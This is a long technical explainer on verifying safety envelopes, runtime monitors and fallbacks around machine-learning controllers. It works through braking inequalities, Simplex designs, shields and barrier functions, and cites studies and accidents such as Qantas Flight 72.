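# Verifying heuristic safety envelopes around machine-learning components whose failures are poorly understood

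## What is a safety envelope, and what makes one heuristic?

A safety envelope is a set of limits on what a machine may do, and the means of enforcing them while it runs. Engineers put envelopes around software that they cannot fully check in advance. Increasingly, that software contains machine learning, such as a neural network that steers a car or picks out pedestrians in a camera image. This software controls the machine inside the limits, and something simpler takes over when the machine reaches one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for this arrangement, including safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers. Control engineers often call it run time assurance.

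A simple case is a car that a neural network drives through a town at up to 50 km/h. The network receives camera images and sets the steering, throttle and brakes. Its builders have added a separate rule that brakes the car fully when a laser range sensor measures an obstacle within 20 m ahead. The rule is a few lines of ordinary code and takes no input from the network.

In this example, the network is the learned component, the machine-learning part whose behaviour the envelope limits. The monitor compares the measured distance with 20 m to determine whether the learned component may keep acting. Full braking is the fallback, the action or simpler controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. This division is appealing because it reduces the number of parts people have to trust. An engineer can examine a distance check and a brake much more thoroughly than a network with millions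 of numerical weights. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes this division as a common way to engineer complex systems, with proposals to standardise it in aviation.

### Where the design came from

The three-part design is older than the current interest in neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described it under the name Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as a way to make software upgrades safer. Factories and defence systems were keeping outdated software because an error in its replacement could stop production or do worse. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this did not solve the upgrade problem. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the old majority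 outvotes them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

Sha and his co-authors dropped the requirement that the programs agree and instead judged a new controller by its effect on the physical plant. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states in between, and wrote safety specifications that exclude the mishap states. A trusted safety unit handled all communication between the new software and everything outside its module, so that it could hold the system in a safe state if the software misbehaved. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and added any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. A pendulum is a favourable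 case because a few equations describe its physics and a simple controller can already balance it.

Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", also the title of his 2001 article. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives an example in which programmers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but never add, delete or alter one. A short check then scans the result once to see whether it is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could take its place.

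Physical control lacks such a convenient check, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test and checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can still recover. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that have more than 25 years of service. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

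This scheme does not depend on why the complex controller is untrustworthy, so it extended easily to machine learning. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adapted the design to neural controllers, including those trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues treated the learned component as untrustworthy by definition and ran it on the same chip as the monitor and fallback, but strictly isolated from them.

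### Provable and heuristic envelopes

A safety envelope is heuristic if its limits come from judgement, tuning or data and nobody has proved that keeping to them prevents the harm. A provable envelope comes with such a proof, given stated assumptions about the world, the sensors and the fallback. Identical braking code could therefore be a provable envelope in one car and a heuristic one in another, if only the first car's makers had done the analysis.

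A tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, shows what the analysis involves in the case of a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is going to. The condition "has not hit the wall" is therefore useless as a limit. The useful limit encloses only the states from which the car can still stop. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest deceleration the brakes can deliver, those are the states with

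*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

A car that starts inside this set and brakes fully when it reaches the edge never leaves the set. Mathematicians call such a set invariant, and they can prove invariance without referring to the controller that brought the car to the edge.

The 20 m rule has no such justification. Its builders may have reasoned that a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) can brake at about 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, and so needs about 12 m to stop. That leaves 8 m, or a little over half a second, for the sensor and the brakes to respond, which seems comfortable. But if the road is slippery and the deceleration is only half as strong, the car needs 24 m. The 20 m figure depends on assumptions about roads, tyres and delays that nobody has written down or checked. The rule also ignores the car's speed, although stopping distance depends on it.

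Nesti and colleagues built an envelope of each kind in the same project. For a Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, they computed a region from which the simple controller is certain to bring the pendulum back to balance. They used Lyapunov's method, which involves finding an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the machine settles. The method is conservative because the region it yields always lies within the true one. Their second machine was a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They write that it is difficult to find equations that include every unsafe situation for systems like this, so they instead set limits on the rover's speed and its distance from obstacles.

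Most real envelopes are only partly heuristic. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry an automatic system that pulls the aircraft out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the system continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull-up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. That part is based on flight mechanics, but the limit on how early the system may step in is based on pilots' judgement. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various angles and speeds, pulled up when they felt they had to, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The engineers used those ratings to set the earliest acceptable intervention at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system has saved lives, including that of an unconscious student pilot whose aircraft it recovered less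 than 3,000 feet above the Arizona desert in May 2016.

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the standard distinction between verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it is the right product for its purpose. Verifying in this narrow sense that the car's code brakes at 20 m would take an afternoon, but establishing whether braking at 20 m prevents collisions is harder and matters more.

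### Hazards, coverage and false alarms

A hazard is a situation that would end in harm if nothing intervened. An error by the network need not create one, since a vehicle that mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry may still stop behind it. A hazard can also arise without such an error, for example if the network recognises the van but the vehicle fails to slow down. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) finds that existing methods mostly watch for wrong predictions by the component, although what matters is whether the whole system is about to violate a safety requirement.

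Coverage is the share of hazards created by the learned component that the envelope turns into safe outcomes. The rest are missed hazards, which arise in two ways. The monitor may fail to detect the hazard, as when the laser beam passes above a low trailer, or it may detect the hazard but the fallback cannot prevent the harm. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when the network swerves it towards a lorry parked 8 m away. Even if the sensor detects the lorry and the car brakes immediately, on dry asphalt it still hits the lorry at nearly 30 km/h.

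A false alarm is an intervention when there was no hazard. The 20 m rule will produce many of them. In a queue moving at 10 km/h, the car could stop in about half a metre, but the vehicle in front is nearly always within 20 m, so the rule triggers unnecessary full braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Ferreira and colleagues discuss almost the same design, a monitor that compares braking distance with the distance of any obstacle a laser detects. They consider it workable for a mobile robot in a factory. They argue that in traffic the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal does not distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car close to unusable.

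Missed hazards trade off against false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20 m to 30 m would reduce missed hazards but multiply false alarms, and the right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where an unnecessary reopening does little harm, with the F-16 system, which one pilot said pilots would probably switch off after a single needless pull-up. The F-16 system's designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

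Published measures are similar. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a safety gain (how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it), a residual hazard (how far it still falls short of a system with a perfect model) and an availability cost. The safety gain can be negative, which means the monitor makes the system more dangerous. All three require knowing what the learned component would output across the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) and what the correct output would be.

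### Poorly characterised failure behaviour

Most parts of a car have a failure model, a description of how they fail and how often. A hydraulic valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. Its manufacturer has tested many copies and can give a rate for each fault. Ordinary software has no comparable rates, but it has a specification, and engineers can trace how a fault in one module would spread to the others.

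A neural network offers neither. Its builders adjust its weights until it performs well on a large set of examples, and there is no record of what any weight is for. Ferreira and colleagues put the lack of a well-defined specification first among the problems machine learning poses for safety engineering. They add that a network can be wrong while reporting high confidence, so its confidence scores are a poor guide to its errors. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of every critical component, which they regard as infeasible for machine learning. They recommend relying less on the learned parts by guarding them with simpler systems.

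A component without a failure model has poorly characterised failure behaviour, even if it rarely fails. The network in the car may drive for months without trouble, and its makers may know precisely how often it mislabels images in a test set. But they have no description of the situations in which it will fail on the road, or of what the car will then do.

Engineers who have to specify monitors notice this lack. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked for five companies, including a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm. The other two were academic researchers who had worked in industry. The interviewees included function developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager, and had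 3 to 25 years of experience.

The study found that monitors are hard to specify partly because practitioners cannot produce failure models. Four interviewees described the model as a black box. One, a developer and test engineer for automated driving, said that when the system misbehaved, his team could not tell whether the fault lay in classification, planning or execution, partly because the supplier would not disclose the details. Five interviewees had trouble defining the metrics and boundary conditions that a monitor should check. The safety manager said that everyone calls confidence scores important, then asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" A principal engineer pointed out that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, gives guidance on acceptable fault rates for hardware but no failure rates for software.

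Ten interviews cannot show how widespread the difficulty is, and the companies' own contact people proposed the interview candidates. A follow-up by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024), *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, offers modest support. In a survey of six specialists from a related research project, all agreed that engineers need better methods for identifying what a monitor should check. Neither study measured how well the companies' monitors worked.

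Anyone can write down the 20 m rule without a failure model, but working out how much the rule achieves requires one. Suppose the network creates *r* hazards per hour of driving and the rule has coverage *c*. Missed hazards then cause *r*(1 − *c*) collisions per hour. With one hazard in 1,000 hours and coverage of 99%, that is one collision in 100,000 hours, plus any harm from false alarms. For the actual car, nobody knows *r*, and nobody knows *c* because it depends on which hazards the network creates. The rule would stop nearly every collision if the network's only fault were to brake late for stationary vehicles on dry roads, but very few if its fault were to swerve at things close by.

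Nobody can list or count the network's hazards beforehand. What evidence, then, would show that braking at 20 m turns enough of them into safe stops on the town's streets, in the weather the car will face there, without causing comparable harm through false alarms?

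## Can an envelope be proved safe whatever the learned component does?

For some machines, an envelope can be proved safe whatever the learned component does. If the envelope's coverage *c* is exactly 1, it catches every hazard the network creates, so the proof needs no model of how often the network fails or why.

An engineer can show that *c* is 1 by considering commands instead of failures. Failures have too many possible causes to list, such as low sun, a gap in the training data or a sticker on a road sign. But the network in the car acts on the world only through the steering, throttle and brakes, and each of these has a limited range. A proof that covers every command within those ranges therefore covers every failure, including those nobody has thought of.

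Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof does not get harder as the network grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the network. But they see such an envelope as a source of extra confidence, not a substitute for some confidence in the controller inside it.

### The induction

The argument is an induction over time. Engineers choose a set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine out of harm indefinitely, and make sure the machine starts in that set. At each check, the monitor lets the learned component act only if the machine is certain to be in the set at the next check. Otherwise the fallback runs, which also keeps the machine in the set because the engineers chose the set that way. So if the machine is in the set at one check, it will be in the set at the next, and because it starts there, it is in the set at every check.

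Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, set out this proof for a train that must stop before a fixed point on the line. A car driving straight at a stationary obstacle obeys the same equations. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *b* the deceleration that the brakes deliver, *A* the strongest acceleration the car can produce and *T* the time between checks. The monitor lets the network act only if

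*vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*.

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the next check if the network commands maximum acceleration. The third is the distance the car then needs to stop from its higher speed.

The safe set is the one from the wall example, *v*² ≤ 2*bd*. If the car is in this set and the inequality tested at each check holds, even the hardest acceleration leaves the car in the set at the next check, and any gentler command leaves it slower and further from the obstacle. If the tested inequality fails, the car brakes. The distance then shrinks at the rate *v*, so 2*bd* falls at the rate 2*bv*. The speed drops at the rate *b*, so *v*² also falls at the rate 2*bv*. The difference between 2*bd* and *v*² therefore stays constant, and the car remains in the set until it stops. No state in the set has a negative *d*, so the car never drives into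 the obstacle. The argument depends on the network only through *A*.

Engineers can check proofs of this kind in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with differential equations.

If checks run every 0.1 s and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², then at 50 km/h it can travel 1.4 m and reach 14.2 m/s before the next check. It needs another 12.6 m to stop from that speed, for a total of about 14.0 m. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the braking distance doubles and the total is about 26.6 m.

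| Speed | Distance needed, braking at 8 m/s² | Distance needed, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.9 m | 1.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 5.5 m | 10.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 14.0 m | 26.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 19.7 m | 37.7 m |

The 20 m rule can thus be proved safe on the dry road, but it fails on the wet one when the obstacle is just beyond 20 m at one check. The car then starts braking 18.6 m away and hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h. At 50 km/h, the rule holds as long as the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 5.4 m/s².

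The dry-road proof holds only up to slightly above 60 km/h, because at higher speeds the car needs more than 20 m to stop. If only the network keeps the car below that speed, the proof depends on the network. The builders could add a separate speed limiter or replace the fixed 20 m with the full inequality. The inequality would also remove most of the false alarms in slow traffic, since at 10 km/h the car needs less than a metre to stop.

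### Computing the safe set

The car on a straight road has two state variables, and the formula for its safe set fits on one line. Most machines have more variables and no such formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to proceed. Engineers can compute the whole set in advance, but this soon becomes intractable for more complex machines. Or the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state at every check and test whether it reaches a smaller set that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as a parked car, an aircraft flying in circles or a spacecraft in a closed orbit around its target. Simulation can handle more complex machines, but long predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors. A simulation that samples the path at intervals also cannot strictly rule out a violation between samples.

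In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did the heavy computation in advance for a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path, and a simple steering law served as the fallback. The team divided the robot's possible offsets and headings relative to the path into cells and ran a reachability analysis for each one, which computes a tube enclosing every route the robot could take from that cell under the fallback. A cell counted as safe if its tube stayed within the limit and ended in a central region where the team had already proved that the fallback settles.

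The analysis took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback, although the problem had only two state variables and one changing parameter, the curvature of the path. On the robot, the monitor took 0.028 ms on average, and 4.1 ms at worst, of each 50 ms control cycle. In 4,000 simulated runs in which the team inverted the main controller's steering for three seconds, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. But the physical robot, whose motion the equations only approximate, exceeded the limit when the monitor checked only one step ahead.

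### Shields

If a system has a finite number of states, an algorithm can construct the envelope, which is then called a shield. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys shields for reinforcement learning, where an agent would otherwise have to try many unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the second signal must follow the first within five steps". They also supply a model of everything in the environment that affects safety.

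The algorithm treats this model as a game that the environment wins if a violation occurs. It marks the violating states as lost, then keeps marking states from which the environment can force the agent into a lost one until there are none left to mark. The shield permits any action that keeps the agent out of the lost states. Some shields offer the agent only these actions, while others replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

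Such a shield blocks nothing that it could safely allow. It needs a verdict on every action in every reachable state, so large environments require long computations and enormous tables. Looking only a limited number of steps ahead reduces this work but gives no guarantee beyond that horizon. Könighofer and colleagues describe a project by Giacobbe and others that used this approach for 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games and produced the safest agents for those games at the time. In environments that involve chance, another variant blocks an action if the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so coverage will be less than 1.

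Shields are even harder to compute for machines that combine continuous physics with discrete decisions. Finding the most permissive shield for such machines is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Practical methods therefore produce somewhat less permissive shields or handle only simpler physics.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function *h* assigns a number to each state. In the definition that Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use, *h* is at least zero wherever the machine may start and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever *h* is not negative, the motion must also satisfy

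d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This allows *h* to fall quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For the car, *h* = 2*bd* − *v*² meets the definition. If the network commands an acceleration *a*, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(*b* + *a*). With the simple choice α(*h*) = *h*, in units of one per second, the condition becomes

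*a* ≤ *h*/(2*v*) − *b*.

On a dry road at 50 km/h, this lets the network accelerate at up to 2.3 m/s² when the obstacle is 30 m away. The car must brake at no less than 3.4 m/s² at 20 m and 6.9 m/s² at 14 m, so it slows down progressively, whereas the 20 m rule applies full braking all at once. Filters of this type usually pass on the permitted command closest to the controller's output.

Finding *h* is the hard part. According to Hobbs and colleagues, software can search for one automatically if the machine's equations are polynomials, but the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that considers only affine functions, which are easy to compute but overly cautious. A valid function must also account for the limits of the motors and brakes. Jäger and colleagues warn that under such limits, or when constraints conflict, there may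 be no command that the filter can permit.

### Trusting neither controller

The methods so far depend on a fallback that engineers have analysed in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its monitor always stores a plan, a sequence of commands whose last command the machine can safely repeat forever. At each step, the learned component proposes one command, and the fallback controller proposes a whole plan beginning with it. The monitor checks this plan against a model of the machine. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check runs out of time, the machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

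The proof is another short induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and only another safe plan can replace it, so the machine is safe at every step whatever either controller does. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem but would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, that the monitor never interferes if the learned component always chooses commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts that plan.

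They tested the design on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. When three aircraft relied on these networks alone, two passed within 175 ft of each other, where anything under 500 ft counts as a near collision. With the monitor added and set to keep the aircraft 1,500 ft apart, the closest approach was 1,602 ft. In the largest test, 15 aircraft with 240 state variables in total stayed at least 1,500.5 ft apart.

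That system is very large for this field, and checking it was feasible because the monitor checks a single plan at a time, not every possible state. However, the simulated aircraft followed their equations exactly, without wind or sensor error, so one simulation of each plan was enough. With uncertainty, the monitor has to compute all the positions that each machine could reach. The team did this for seven ground robots with 28 state variables, and each check took about two milliseconds. The robots' equations are linear, which makes the computation much easier than it would be for aircraft.

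### Proofs with unknown quantities

A cautious builder could assume wet-road braking of 4 m/s² everywhere, but then the car would keep 26.6 m away from every obstacle at 50 km/h, even on dry asphalt. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues propose that engineers prove the inequality once, with symbols in place of the uncertain figures, and that the machine fill in the values while it runs.

In one of their models, a train's actual acceleration is *θu* + *φ*, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and *θ* and *φ* are unknown constants. The monitor's calculation uses only the braking available at the lowest plausible *θ* and the highest plausible *φ*. As measurements narrow the bounds, that guaranteed braking increases and the monitor permits more. The proof requires that tighter bounds only ever enlarge the safe set, so new measurements cannot make a safe state unsafe. For the car, measurements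 establishing a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² would cut the distance needed at 50 km/h from 26.6 m to 18.2 m.

Because measurements are noisy, the guarantee now holds only with some probability, and it depends on the noise having the distribution the engineers assumed. A constant also poorly describes the grip of a road that is dry before a junction and wet after it. Feng and colleagues treat a similar case, a track whose slope varies along its length, and let the train infer a local bound from nearby measurements. This works because their model includes a known limit on how sharply the slope can change. Road grip has no obvious limit of this kind, since it can drop within centimetres at the edge of a patch of ice.

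### Proofs about networks

If a network never issues a command that the monitor would refuse, the fallback never has to take over. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents VerSAILLE, a method for proving that a network never issues such a command. The method starts from an envelope already proved safe. A technique called ModelPlex turns that proof into a formula for the acceptable commands in each state, and a verifier searches the safe set for any state in which the network's output breaks the formula. If an exhaustive search finds none, the envelope's guarantee carries over to the network with no time limit. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* explains that tools that analyse the network and the machine together step by step have to approximate, and that in practice their guarantees cover seconds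 at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They examined eight cases, one for each previous advisory, with the other aircraft in level flight. The networks were safe in two cases and unsafe in six, and the verifier found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe states in each of the six. In one example, a pilot is climbing on the network's advice when the advice switches to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The team also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

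The largest network verified with VerSAILLE had 270 neurons, and its inputs were a few physical quantities such as relative height and vertical speed. A network that interprets camera images is far larger, and nobody has a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. VerSAILLE also lacks the main advantage of an envelope, because engineers need access to the network's weights and have to repeat the proof after retraining.

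Networks can also supply the barrier function *h* when engineers cannot derive one, but someone must then check that the trained candidate meets the definition in every state. The work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A simple grid check with 100 points per variable needs 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Henzinger and colleagues instead check the candidate during operation, and only in states the machine might soon reach. At each observation, one routine computes a region certain to contain the machine's state for a short time ahead, and another verifies the candidate throughout that region.

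They prove that the warning comes in time if each check finishes before the next observation and looks ahead by two observation intervals plus the time that the emergency response needs. The method requires no access to the controller, and they demonstrated it in a case study of a satellite rendezvous. But the theorem covers only the warning. Showing that the emergency response then saves the machine requires a separate proof.

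### Proofs of the monitor's code

These theorems concern formulas, but a car runs compiled code. A numerical overflow in the distance check would make the braking proof irrelevant. Machine-checked proofs can exclude such errors, but until 2026 they took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

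The guarantees apply only to 239 test programs, to inputs below 64 MB and to a modelled processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors. Claude also proved that a decompression routine in the Linux kernel conforms to its published specification, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof that covers a Linux program on an ordinary x86 processor from start to finish. Frontier models and human experts developed it together. Proofs about compiled code also remove the need to trust the compiler.

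No one needs to trust the AI that writes the proof, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that this checker rejects anything invalid, so a model that hallucinates just has to try again.

This is promising for monitors because they are small. OpenNET reports that a typical program in Anthropic's project had about 18,000 processor instructions, while the braking inequality takes a dozen arithmetic operations. The builders of an envelope can now reasonably aim to prove that the compiled monitor never crashes and that, even with rounding errors, it lets the network act only when the inequality holds. They need both parts, because a monitor could avoid crashing and still always let the network act.

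Making proofs easier to produce does not improve the inequality being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

### What the proof leaves open

Monitors can check some of the assumptions while the machine runs. Mitsch describes how ModelPlex also derives checks that compare the environment's behaviour with the model. Such a check helps only if it reveals the problem early enough. For example, detecting a car's weak brakes during an emergency stop is too late.

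For the braking rule on the dry road, the proof covers every throttle and brake command the network could issue, provided that all of the following are true:

1. The car moves in a straight line as the equations describe, and no command makes it accelerate at more than 3 m/s².
2. Full braking delivers at least 8 m/s² from the moment it begins until the car stops.
3. The sensor detects every obstacle, and the monitor receives the true distance and speed, or values whose maximum error the engineers have added to the inequality.
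4. The monitor completes a check every 0.1 s and the brakes respond at once. At 50 km/h, the 20 m rule has enough slack for a total delay of just under 0.4 s.
5. The car starts inside the safe set, and no obstacle first appears closer than the distance the car needs.
6. Obstacles stay where they are. For moving obstacles, the engineers need a limit on how they can move and a new proof.
7. The network can reach the throttle and brakes only through the monitor, and it cannot alter the monitor or delay it.
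8. The monitor's code and the hardware it runs on compute the inequality correctly. AI-written proofs can now settle this for the code.
9. If the monitor uses the fixed 20 m, something other than the network keeps the car below about 60 km/h.
10. If the car estimates its own braking figure, the measurement noise has the assumed distribution and the grip changes no faster than the model allows.
11. Driving into the obstacle ahead is the only harm that matters, so that hard braking and standing still are always safe.

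## Where do real envelopes fail to meet the conditions of such a proof?

Every condition on that list is a claim about the world that the proof cannot establish. Accident investigators have found similar claims to be false in machines in daily passenger service. The failures fall into four groups: a sensor delivers a wrong value, the world does not behave as the equations predict, the fallback does harm, or the monitor checks a property that is a poor indicator of danger. Three of the cases come from airliners with no machine learning on board, but they are relevant because the problems were in sensors, monitors and fallbacks, which any envelope needs.

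### Wrong measurements

On a dry road at 50 km/h, the car needs 14 m to stop and the rule brakes at 20 m, so the margin is 6 m. Suppose the laser overestimates distances by 7 m. When the obstacle is 13 m away, the monitor receives a reading of just over 20 m, calculates correctly from that wrong distance, and lets the network accelerate for another 0.1 s. The car then brakes fully and hits the obstacle at about 14 km/h.

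On 7 October 2008, false data caused an accident that injured at least 119 people on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft's flight control computers limit its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, because a wing stalls if this angle grows too large. When the measured angle is too high, the computers push the nose down. In effect, they form a safety envelope around the pilots.

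*In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the accident to one of the three units that supply this measurement. The unit began to send brief false values, some above 50 degrees. If one unit disagreed with the other two, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single spikes, but when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted it. They pitched the aircraft down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling.

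The envelope, not the pilots, was at fault. Its designers had not considered that a sensor could fail with this timing. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all missed the flaw, and it caused no other known upset in over 28 million flight hours. According to the ATSB, Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it. That repair relies on the other two units being right. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a design that duplicates everything else.

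If engineers know the largest possible error, they can subtract it from every reading. With errors of up to 7 m, the car on the dry road would have to brake at a reading of 21 m instead of 14 m. But this error is hard to find when a neural network estimates the distance from images, because a slight change to an image can change its estimate greatly.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, recompute the error bound at every step. They simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s while a network estimated its position on the runway from camera images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. An attacker could alter every pixel by up to a fixed amount. For each image received, a verification tool bounds the network's possible outputs across all images whose pixels differ from it by no more than that amount. Adding the network's ordinary error gives a box of positions and headings that must contain the true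 one. The filter then applies the invariance test to the worst point in the box. If the proposed steering command could lead out of the safe set from there, the filter replaces it with the command whose worst case over the box is best.

The attack drove the aircraft off the runway when the filter was not used, but with the filter the aircraft stayed on it, as did 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the images. Each step took about 0.03 s of a 0.1 s cycle. Rober and colleagues also compared their filter with three earlier methods on a one-dimensional problem, one of which assumes the same maximum error everywhere and so is too cautious where the measurements are good. When the errors grew, two of the methods could guarantee only a region larger than the safe one, and the third sometimes found no permissible command.

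The guarantee holds only if one steering direction is safe for every dangerous point in the box. If the box is so wide that the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, a left turn might take it off one side and a right turn off the other. The engineers must also supply two numbers, the attacker's strength and the network's ordinary error. They get the ordinary error from calibration after training, which can use only images that somebody has collected or generated. Snow on the runway could cause a larger error than any of those images did, and the box might then no longer contain the aircraft.

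In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) measured what happens when the assumed error is wrong. In their simulations, about 65 delivery drones shared a set of routes, and a learned policy adjusted each drone's speed to keep it 100 m from the others. An attacker falsified the drones' satellite positions by up to 60 m. A safety filter worked out the most dangerous arrangement of traffic consistent with the false readings and gave it to the policy as input.

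With an allowance of 42 m, the filter cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per simulated episode to 0.02. With an allowance of 6 m, it achieved little once the real errors reached 15 m. When the satellite signal was accurate, however, the 42 m allowance raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. The size of this increase is uncertain, since it amounts to about two versus eight events in 100 episodes, but the direction is plausible because the policy was reacting to dangers that did not exist.

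### A world outside the equations

The car's equations describe the road with a single number, the deceleration *b*, and the proof no longer held on the wet road because *b* was halved. Engineers can measure grip and put bounds on it, but people are harder to model because no law of physics determines when somebody steps off a kerb.

A cautious designer could assume that someone may appear from behind a parked van at any moment. The braking inequality then limits a car on a dry road to about 28 km/h if it must stop for a person who appears 5 m ahead, and to about 11 km/h if the person may appear 1 m ahead. A car that obeyed the stricter limit beside every parked vehicle would be too slow to be of much use in a town.

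In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the child had minor injuries. Such a collision can happen without a fault in either the component or the envelope. Here, the assumption that no obstacle first appears closer than the stopping distance failed, and the only sure repair is to drive more slowly wherever something blocks the view.

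Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, assumes that other road users behave reasonably. David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024) uses RSS as its example of what a proof could achieve. Near a pedestrian, for instance, a car must be able to accelerate for a set reaction time, then brake, and still stay 50 cm clear. Manheim first wrote that if everyone followed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic answered that pedestrians do not follow RSS and that a road may be more slippery than the car estimates. Manheim then limited the claim to accidents the cars cause and listed more exceptions.

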